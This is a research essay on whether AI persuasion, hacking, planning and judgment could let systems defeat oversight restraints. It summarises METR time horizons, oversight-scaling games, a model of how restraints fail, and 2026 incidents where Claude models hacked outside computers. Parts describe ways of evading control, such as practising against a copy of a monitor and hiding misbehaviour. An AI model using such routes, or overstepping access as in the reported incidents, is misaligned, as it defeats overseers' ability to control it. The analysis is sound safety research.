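For hacking, we would need scores from many people who had attempted the same tasks. AISI has completion times from some experts, but too few on its longest tasks to estimate how much experts differ. Its trend in time horizons has no obvious counterpart in persuasion, because a time horizon can keep doubling as long as there are longer tasks, while an opinion can't move past the end of the scale.

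A rougher method is to compare when AI began to beat skilled people at each skill. AI was more persuasive than elite debaters by late 2025. Around then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably complete only hacking tasks that took experts 16 minutes or less. The results on 12-hour tasks, simulated networks and cryptographic flaws all came in 2026. By this standard, AI passed skilled people at persuasion first, and at hacking within about a year after that.

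The order reverses if we compare AI with ordinary people. Most adults can't break into a computer, so a model that solves even simple hacking tasks outperforms them. But nearly everyone has a lifetime of practice at persuasion, and early studies did not consistently find AI better at it than ordinary people. Human skill varies far more at hacking than at persuading strangers, where the range is only from about 5 points for ordinary people to 10 for coached champions.

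Whether AI is better than its overseers at persuasion or hacking therefore depends on who the overseers are. A company can hire security experts who are vastly better than the average employee at protecting a network, but it may not be able to hire anyone vastly better at winning an argument. Resisting persuasion is a different skill from persuading, however, and may vary more from person to person.

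This evidence doesn't settle the simultaneity claim. A gap of a year or less between the two skills would be much shorter than the seventy years between multiplication and housework, and would leave overseers little time to replace one restraint with another. But this estimate of the gap rests on comparing debates with strangers to attacks on undefended networks, and neither is much like defeating a real restraint.

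### What the tests leave out

None of these experiments tested whether AI can persuade a trained overseer who knows that it may be trying to manipulate them. The people in the persuasion studies had no reason to be suspicious and nothing to lose by changing their minds. An overseer may have colleagues to consult, written rules to follow and a job to protect.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, so knowledge may protect people a little. They also cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive, but such a label is a much weaker warning than being told that the writer wants to trick you into opening a door.

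The average change in opinion also hides the cases that matter most to overseers. An average of 13 points could mean that everybody moved 13 points, or that about one person in seven moved 90 points and the rest did not move at all. A system that can choose whom to approach needs only one person of the second kind. (The real results lie somewhere in between. Of the people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.)

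Some omissions could make AI look weaker than it is. The persuaders and their partners were strangers, whereas an overseer may work with the same AI system every day for months and come to trust it. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

The experiments also measure what models can do when told to persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that such studies do not track how often models resort to manipulation. A restraint should hold even if a model manipulates people at every opportunity, but overseers would still like to know how likely that is.

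The hacking tests have similar gaps. AISI's published ranges had no security team responding to the attack, though the institute is working on adding active defences. The overseers of an AI system also have an advantage over most companies, because they know where the attack would come from. They can record everything the system does and cut off its network access. But the system may have helped write the software they use to watch it.

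The persuasion and hacking tests also don't show what an AI system could do with both skills together, because the persuasion tests gave no access to anyone's computer and the hacking tests included no security team to talk out of raising an alarm. A system good at both could look for the weakest point in whatever restrains it, whether that is a person or a program.

A better test would measure AI systems against actual restraints. Trained reviewers could handle a mix of harmless and harmful requests, knowing that some came from an AI system trying to deceive them. Skilled people could make the same harmful requests for comparison. A second team could defend a network against an AI system they knew was trying to escape. Persuasion and hacking could then both be measured by the share of attempts that get past the restraint.

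## How well can AI systems plan and exercise judgment over long tasks?

The best AI systems can now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person about a week, if a computer can check the result. Their judgment is less dependable when nobody can quickly tell whether a decision was right, although they already beat experts at designing some experiments. Both abilities matter for restraining AI systems, because a system trying to get around its overseers might have to follow a plan for days or weeks and guess what they would notice without being able to test it first.

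### How METR measures long tasks

The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). AISI also uses it for hacking. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long it takes the AI. GPT-4's 50% time horizon is about 4 minutes, which means it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 4 minutes.

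Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure. METR put together 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with a program that scores the answer. Typically about four engineers attempt each task against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure instead. Each AI then attempts the tasks several times without help, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

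$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. A more capable AI has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which $p(t)$ is 50%, which is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes.

If $\beta$ is about 0.69, for example, each doubling of the length halves the AI's odds of success (its chance of succeeding divided by its chance of failing). An AI with a 50% time horizon of 4 hours would then have these success rates:

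| Time a skilled person needs | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's success rate | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The model's 80% time horizon is an hour, a quarter of its 50% time horizon, so the success rate matters a lot when comparing time horizons.

An AI with a 50% success rate tends to succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each one. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated attempts by the same AI at the same task and found that 83% of the sets were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. An AI with a 4-hour time horizon is therefore more like a worker who can reliably do about half of all 4-hour tasks and can't do the rest, so letting it try again helps less than the 50% rate suggests.

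### METR's update of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that they were doubling every seven months, or growing a little over threefold a year.

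The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one task, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal agrees, but adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". Both reports could be right if a design can just clear the bar and still not be one METR would use.

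In another new task, models scored philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

The way models are trained likely explains the weaker results. Companies improve models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works well when a computer can check thousands of answers, but badly when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that other skills may not have sped up as much.

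METR had only a few judgment tasks, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. Most of the human completion times for the longer tasks are estimates, because paying several engineers to spend a week or more on each task would be slow and expensive.

The result on test design matters for restraining AI because overseers need new tests whenever models become too capable for the old ones, and they can't yet leave the design of those tests to AI.

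### How often agents succeed at OpenAI

METR's tasks are tests with complete instructions and an automatic score. OpenAI has published figures on the work its own researchers give to AI agents. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, compared with 23% in March.

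Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of those that involved inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. These results do not fit a simple division between work that a computer can check and work that needs judgment, because the agents did much worse on inference code even though a computer can check whether it runs and how fast.

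These rates come from tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they depend on that choice as well as on the agents' abilities. Suppose agents complete 80% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers give them equal numbers of each. The overall rate is 50%. Now suppose the agents improve to 90% and 40%, and researchers respond by giving them four hard tasks for every routine one. The overall rate is still 50%, although the agents are better at both. The rate can also rise without the agents improving, if researchers learn what agents do badly and stop asking for it.

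An earlier post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), reported in September that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks and that the agents were succeeding more often. If so, the rise from 23% to 46% probably understates how much the agents improved, at least on tasks of the same length.

The September post also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 46% success rate on much shorter tasks, because such a system need not succeed every time and many of the researchers' tasks may not be well defined. People at OpenAI still decide which ideas and results to pursue.

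### Do benchmarks exaggerate?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam argues that the best-known charts of AI progress badly mislead people about work outside benchmarks. He compares time horizons from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, according to Faisal's summary, Naam puts the time horizon for real work at about 9 minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. The benchmark estimates for the same models are roughly six hours and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times longer. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world time horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

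Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to score them. That is plausible, and METR added its messier tasks for a similar reason. But the factor of 33 is less reliable than it looks. The six to nine hours come from a formula that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, not from METR measurements, and the index was not built to predict performance on long tasks. Naam also had no comparable figures from Anthropic, whose models may be better at real work.

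Naam discusses another objection, that some workplace tasks are impossible. Suppose 15% of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible because information is missing or the idea is mistaken. An agent would then have to complete 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks. If each doubling of task length halves the agent's odds of success, as in the table above, its 80% time horizon would be a quarter of what it would be without impossible tasks. Its 50% time horizon would fall by only about 30%. So impossible tasks could account for a factor of four, which would still leave a factor of about eight.

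OpenAI's figures also suggest that task length is not the agents' main difficulty. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted two curves to models' results on a set of mathematical problems. One was METR's. In the other, success falls exponentially with the time a person needs, as it would if every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. The two curves ranked the models in much the same way. But if OpenAI's agents faced this constant risk and completed 80% of 16-minute tasks, they would complete only about 8% of 3-hour tasks. The reported rate for tasks of two to four hours is 46%. Many failures must therefore depend on something other than length, such as the kind of work or how well the researcher explained it.

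A model's time horizon is therefore a poor guide for overseers judging whether it can do a particular task. A model with a short workplace time horizon can still complete many long tasks, some of which could be dangerous.

### Is a longer task a harder one?

Nguyen and Fithian criticize the scale of METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They dropped this assumption and estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems had solved it, then compared that difficulty with human time.

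Tasks' difficulty for AI rose with their length over most of the range, but barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The fitted curve also predicted success better than METR's approach on tasks not used to fit it.

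The damage to METR's chart is limited. The flat stretch mostly affects older models, with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. They also gave each AI an ability score that does not use human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published estimates. So the chart may measure AI's ability at software tasks well even where its figures in minutes and hours are wrong.

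However, nobody knows whether difficulty mostly rises slowly or steeply with length among tasks that take days or weeks, the range the newest models have now reached. If it rises slowly over the next stretch, a modest improvement could extend time horizons from a week to several months. If it rises steeply, time horizons could stall even as models kept getting better. Either outcome would disrupt a plan to tighten restraints when the time horizon reached a chosen length.

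In some other kinds of work, the time a task takes humans hardly predicts whether AI systems will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a low correlation for questions about videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons were less certain. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Including people who failed a task, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger engineers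 did the harder tasks. If they did, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

### Is judgment one skill?

Tests of AI judgment have given very different results depending on the kind of decision, though people often speak of judgment, or "research taste", as a single ability that AI either has or lacks.

The most impressive result is in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well a model designs experiments in AI research. For each of eight open-ended problems, the model decides which experiment to run and what the outcome means. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes the programs, so the comparison depends less on coding skill. The model can use up to 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, within 120 hours of real time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and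 used the best human attempt as the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the computing to reach the same score. The 95% interval for this ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems, but all of it is above 1. Claude Opus 5.5 also cost about one thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts.

The speed of progress depends on the measure. The efficiency of the best models has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Measured by final score, progress did not accelerate, and the doubling time was 14.6 months throughout. Both can be true if extra computing brings diminishing gains, because a small improvement in score is then equivalent to a large increase in computing.

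Two features of TasteVal may help explain why a model could beat experts on it but fail to design a test that METR wants to use. The model sees the result of each experiment before it chooses the next, so it can recover from a bad choice. It also works on a problem that someone else picked, so TasteVal does not measure the choice of problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste.

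*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Graders compared each proposal with a summary of a published paper by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which was which. They judged the research questions and the research designs separately. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, while nearly all the leading models released since January 2026 produced better designs than his. But graders thought that answering most of these newer models' questions would teach less about American politics than answering Snyder's.

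The result on questions is hard to interpret because the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were good. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question in such a field is well defined. If experts can't agree, an AI has no clear standard to meet, and rating its questions worse than people's may mean little more than that they are different.

Researchers at Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). They had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals, discuss their disagreements and score them again, then kept 92 pairs of proposals on which opinions were strong. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, luck could move a score by about 10 points either way, so the model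 may have done little better than chance.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite of Hall and Myers, whose models were better at the concrete design than at the broad question. They gave AI agents the research literature up to 2025 and compared the agents' proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The agents matched people on broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. The scoring may explain much of the difference between the two studies, since an agent in *IdeaTaste* gets no credit for a good approach that nobody published that year.

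These studies suggest that judgment isn't a single skill. Current models seem good at choosing the next step towards a fixed goal, especially when they can see the result of the last step, but much less reliable at deciding which goals are worth pursuing. In Mollick's tests, Fable 5.2 similarly fixed problems quickly but often didn't notice them. But the studies used different models, fields and standards, so they can't show whether the various kinds of judgment improve together.

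### Long plans against a restraint

A long plan requires persistence as well as judgment. METR observed in 2025 that agents had more trouble with stringing actions together than with single steps. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by the company Andon Labs, each model ran a simulated vending machine for months of simulated time, ordering stock and setting prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one person who tried it, but some runs failed after the model forgot an order or misread a delivery date. In one run, it treated its business as closed and then tried to report the machine's $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

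A model too unreliable to stay on task for long would be bad at carrying out a secret plan. METR's results show that today's agents can stay on task for far longer than earlier ones, so overseers can no longer count on a long plan failing without their intervention.

AI systems' weak judgment may protect overseers more from deception than from hacking. A plan to deceive overseers gives the system little feedback until somebody notices it, and then it may be too late to try anything else. The system would have to predict which actions would look suspicious and decide when to wait, and models still handle similar decisions badly. A hacker usually knows at once whether a password worked.

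This protection disappears if the system can practise against its monitor. With a copy of the monitoring program, an AI could test thousands of versions of a plan and keep those that raised no alarm. This would turn a problem that called for judgment into one whose answers a computer can check, and AI is strongest at problems of that kind. Overseers therefore have good reason to keep AI systems from accessing the programs that monitor them and the records of what those programs catch.

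## When does a restraint fail if ability is a profile?

A restraint fails when an AI system has all the skills needed for at least one way of getting past it. A system with lower average ability can therefore defeat a restraint that holds against a system with a higher average.

### Which skill does each restraint have to withstand?

Each kind of restraint depends mainly on the system being weak at one skill:

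| Restraint | Skill it must withstand | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the network | Hacking | The barrier is made of software and hardware |
| Human approval | Persuasion | A person decides whether the action goes ahead |
| Monitoring | Concealment | Overseers can act only on what they notice |
| Slow review | Planning | Overseers check days or weeks of work together before it takes effect |

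Shutdown has no row of its own because it depends on someone seeing a reason to use it. If monitoring fails, a working off switch may go unused.

Restraints match abilities only roughly, because monitoring has to withstand hacking as well as concealment. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent AI agents were capable enough to hack other companies but still seem relatively bad at hiding what they did from human reviewers. They left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning and in computer logs. But those records help only if the system can't tamper with them, so Rein wants companies to protect the tools that record and display an AI's behaviour as carefully as any other critical security system.

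A restraint can also weaken while the system's skills stay the same. Companies often use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. For example, if a new model wrote down less of its reasoning, its monitors would have less to read and could miss misbehavior even if the model were no better at concealing it.

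### Routes and margins

In a simple model of restraints that depend on several skills, a route is one way a restraint could fail, described only by the skills it requires and the minimum level of each. A route opens when the system reaches the required level on every skill in it. The restraint fails when at least one route opens.

For each skill in a route, the surplus is the system's score minus the required score. The margin by which the system defeats the restraint is then

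$$M = \max_{r}\ \min_{k}\ (s_k - t_{rk})$$

where $s_k$ is the system's score on skill $k$, and $t_{rk}$ is the score that route $r$ requires. The minimum covers only the skills that the route requires. We take the smallest surplus within a route because the system needs all of those skills, and the largest result across routes because it needs only one route. The restraint fails if $M$ is zero or more.

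In this invented example, a score of 0 is the level of a typical overseer, and the restraint has two routes:

| | Persuasion | Hacking | Planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A requires | – | 2 | 0 | |
| Route B requires | 2 | – | 1 | |
| System X | −0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| System Z | 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

On route A, system X has a surplus of 1 in hacking and 0.5 in planning, so its result is 0.5. On route B, it falls short by 2.5 in persuasion and 0.5 in planning, so its result is −2.5. The larger result is 0.5, so system X defeats the restraint.

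System Z has the higher average score but can't get past the restraint by either route. On route A, its hacking is 0.1 too low. On route B, it is just persuasive enough, but its planning is 0.1 too low. Its margin is −0.1, so the restraint holds. An overseer who ranked the two systems by average score would wrongly treat System Z as the greater risk.

That does not make system Z safe, because an improvement of 0.1 in either hacking or planning would open a route, and no test of these skills is that precise. If each of system Z's scores has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, there is about a 31% chance that its true hacking score is at least 2 and about a 15% chance that route B is open. The chance that at least one route is already open is about 40%.

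The model is more reliable for showing that a restraint fails than that it holds, because adding a route that overseers overlooked can raise the margin but never lower it. A margin of 0.5 calculated from two known routes indicates that the restraint fails, however many other routes exist, whereas a margin of −0.1 is reassuring only if the list of routes is complete.

Overseers can lower the margin by closing a route or by making it require more ability. They can also combine restraints. If a system has to get past two restraints to do any damage, its overall margin is the smaller of its margins against each. Suppose route A is the only way past one restraint and route B the only way past another. System X defeats the first but is far from defeating the second, so the pair would stop it. If getting past either one were enough, the overall margin would be the larger of the two margins, and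 the second restraint would add nothing against system X.

Because AI abilities are uneven, overseers have a reason to combine restraints that take different skills to defeat. If two barriers both depend on the system being bad at hacking, a single improvement in its hacking may defeat both.

### When would one number be enough?

A single number would be enough if every system's skills kept the same proportions. Suppose that each score is $s_k = a_k g$, where $g$ is general ability and $a_k$ is a positive constant for that skill. Skill $k$ then reaches the level required by route $r$ when $g = t_{rk}/a_k$. The route opens when the last of its skills gets there, and the restraint fails when the first route opens:

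$$g^* = \min_{r}\ \max_{k}\ \frac{t_{rk}}{a_k}$$

If a company's models are always twice as good at hacking as at persuasion or planning, they score $2g$ at hacking and $g$ at each of the other two. Route A opens when $g$ is 1 and route B when $g$ is 2. The restraint fails when route A opens, with a hacking score of 2 and the other two scores at 1. That company could safely use an overall score as an alarm if it had measured the proportions and knew all the routes.

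The first company could not share its alarm with a competitor, though. If another company's models are twice as good at planning as at the other two skills, their scores are $g$, $g$ and $2g$, and neither route opens until $g$ is 2. Their average score is then about 2.7, compared with 1.3 for the first company. The alarm therefore works only if the skills are in the same proportions in every system it covers, and stay that way as companies change their training methods.

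A weaker condition than fixed proportions is enough. General ability must determine the level of every skill, and no skill may fall as general ability rises. Skills A and B in the earlier example met this condition because B was always 30 points behind A.

Even then, different restraints need not fail together. Suppose route A is the only way past one restraint and route B is the only way past another. The first company's models then defeat the first restraint when $g$ is 1 and the second when $g$ is 2, even though all three of their skills pass the overseers' level when $g$ is 0. In this case, the predictability claim is true but the simultaneity claim is false.

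### Measuring how oversight depends on general ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure the link between general ability and the skills that matter for oversight. They had AI models play four games in which one player, the Houdini, tries to defeat oversight and the other, the Guard, tries to prevent it. They gave each model separate ratings for the two roles, using the Elo system from chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

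$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where $E_H$ is the Houdini's rating in that game and $E_G$ is the Guard's. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time, and one 800 points behind wins about 1% of the time. This is more realistic than the sharp thresholds in the route model, because a slightly weaker overseer still wins quite often.

A second equation links a model's rating in one game, $E_d$, to its general ability, $g$:

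$$E_d(g) = \begin{cases} E_{1} & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_{1} + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{2} & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$, a model is too weak to play properly, and small gains in general ability don't help. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, its rating rises by $\alpha$ points for each point of general ability. Above $g_2$, it plays as well as anyone can, so it stops improving. Tic-tac-toe has such a ceiling, since two perfect players always draw.

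Engels and colleagues first tested this on a counting game, where players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total and the one who says "21" wins. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. As general ability increased, the models' skill at the game stayed flat, then rose, then levelled off once they had found the perfect strategy.

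The same lead in general ability can leave one restraint fairly strong and another almost useless, depending on the slope $\alpha$. If both players are on the same line and a Houdini has a general lead of 400 points, the Guard's chance of winning is 24% when $\alpha$ is 0.5, 9% when it is 1, and 1% when it is 2.

The two roles had different lines in the real games. In Mafia, a group tried to identify the player secretly working against it. In Debate, a judge had to pick the correct side after two models argued. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspected programs for a hidden flaw. In Wargames, the models acted out a story about an AI trying to escape from a company.

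| Game | Houdini's skill as general ability rises | Guard's skill as general ability rises | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Improves | Improves faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Stays about the same | Improves | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Improves faster | Improves slowly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stays about the same | Improves | 9.4% |

The success rates are for a general gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the system it must ultimately oversee, and they fall further as the gap grows. Engels and colleagues calculated them from the fitted lines, assuming that oversight can happen in stages and using the number of stages that gave the best result. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one that is stronger still. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages with a 70% chance each would both succeed 49% of the time.

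The 51.7% for Debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time. Debate is therefore not much safer than the others. Oversight did worst in Wargames even though stronger Houdinis were no better at that game, presumably because the Guards started at a large disadvantage. To judge a restraint, overseers therefore need to know who starts ahead as well as how quickly each side improves.

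Backdoor Code shows how a rising score can hide a skill that isn't improving. To win, a Houdini had to write a program that worked but had a flaw the Guard didn't notice. More capable Houdinis won more often, but only because more of their programs worked. Among programs that worked and had a flaw, those from stronger models were no more likely to fool the Guard. In the route model's terms, the game required coding and concealment, and only coding improved. An overseer who watched only the win rate might have concluded that the models were becoming more deceptive.

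These are games between AI models from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers told the Houdinis to behave badly. Engels and colleagues note that acting out an escape is very different from escaping, and that the flaws hidden in their games were simpler than those in real attacks. The success rates are therefore poor estimates for real overseers, who may be people with AI help. The differences between the games are more informative. Even when the researchers assumed that one number determined every skill, a given gap in that number affected each kind of oversight differently.

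The levelling off above $g_2$ also affects how useful the existence claim is. If the skill that a restraint has to withstand stops improving below the level needed to defeat it, no system can get far enough ahead in that skill, whatever its general ability. The existence claim would then be of little use for that restraint. Nobody has shown that a real restraint works like tic-tac-toe, and the success rates above assume that none of the skills level off.

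### Are uneven systems safer?

An uneven system can be more or less dangerous than an even one with the same average, depending on what it has to do. A strong skill can defeat a particular restraint well before the system is strong overall. System X and an even system that scores 1 on all three skills both average 1.0. System X gets past the restraint in the example by route A because it is very good at hacking. The even system falls short by 1 in hacking on route A and by 1 in persuasion on route B, so the restraint holds easily.

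Suppose a plan to cause lasting harm requires a score of at least 1 on each of the three skills. The even system could carry it out, but system X could not, because it is 1.5 short in persuasion and 0.5 short in planning. Being three times as good as the even system at hacking doesn't make up for these shortfalls.

In their paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues argue that a very jagged system may be a specialist that can't carry out complex plans across several fields by itself. It would still depend on people to make up for its weaknesses, and people would probably oversee it more closely because of them. Morris and colleagues conclude that such a system "arguably" poses a lower risk of escaping human control than one with more even abilities.

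Uneven skills also allow early warnings, which a strong common core would make unlikely. System X gets past the restraint before it can carry out the harmful plan, so its overseers have a chance to discover the failure and fix it. If the even system improved until it scored 2 on everything, it would already be able to carry out the plan when it got past the restraint.

But the argument has limits, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge several of them. They call for experiments on how jaggedness relates to real risks, because so far there is only an argument. They also warn that a system with superhuman skill in a narrow field and too little common sense to use it safely could cause accidents or help criminals. A system that is excellent at hacking and bad at everything else can do a lot of damage without taking over.

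A system's weak skills also restrain it less as they improve. Morris and colleagues expect complex catastrophes to require a combination of skills, so improving a system's weakest skills could make possible many plans that one missing skill had blocked. A system does not become safer just because its strongest skill improves faster than its weakest. In the example, raising system X's hacking from 3 to 5 would make it more jagged without making any plan harder for it.

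The prediction that companies would oversee a jagged system more closely may be wrong. In the study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants often accepted GPT-4's wrong answers on a task it was bad at. A company impressed by a system's coding might also give it more freedom than its judgment justifies.

Several restraints can also fail together when a system gains a single missing skill. Suppose that defeating isolation requires scores of at least 2 on hacking and 1 on planning, while defeating human approval requires at least 2 on persuasion and 1 on planning. A system that scores 3 on hacking, 3 on persuasion and 0.9 on planning can defeat neither. If its planning score rises to 1, it can defeat both. The simultaneity claim can therefore be true of a very uneven system if every restraint depended on the same weakness.

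### A failed restraint and the harm that follows

A system that gets past a restraint must still do something harmful to cause a catastrophe, and that takes further skills, time and a tendency to act that way. Several incidents in 2026 show how far a failed restraint can be from a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the environment connected to the real internet. The models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

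In these cases, the models needed no skill to get past their isolation, whatever level of hacking it was meant to require. Hacking skill mattered only afterwards, when the models entered other people's systems. Overseers who use the route model should therefore base its thresholds on how the restraint actually works rather than on how it was designed to work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Once a restraint has failed, the harm depends on the system's goals, so a model without these problems might have found the same open connection and done no harm with it.

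Failures can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, and reported them in July. That search missed the fourth, which happened in January and was discovered only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In an OpenAI incident that Rein cites, monitoring worked much faster. It flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the agent two and a half hours after that, which would be soon enough for a system that needs a week to do serious harm but not for one that needs an hour. For a very fast system, overseers may need a restraint that blocks actions automatically, because even a monitor that is almost never wrong is little use if nobody acts on its warning in time.

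### Which missing skill does a safety claim depend on?

When a company says that its models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it is claiming that, for each dangerous route, the models lack at least one skill the route requires. The questions to ask under the route model are which skill is missing, how far short the models fall and how quickly they are improving at it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a good test case. One part assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from models with bad goals. The company raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" in February to "low" because of the hacking incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The first of the report's eight main claims is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm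 unnoticed. Later claims concern the models' goals and the company's safeguards. Anthropic is less confident about some of the safeguards. It thinks the safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe bad goals that nobody had discovered.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the training meant to give the models good goals. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public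 evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

"Limited capabilities" can't mean limited hacking or persuasion, since today's best systems are very good at both. The missing skill could be concealment, which would fit Anthropic's first claim and the evidence that agents left behind in recent incidents. Those incidents show that some agents are bad at concealment, but they can't show that all of them are, because we know only about the incidents that somebody noticed.

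Concealment is also hard to test, because a system that was good at it might be able to hide that skill too. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. A model that recognises a test could behave differently during it.

Another candidate is judgment over long projects. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the risk report covers, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

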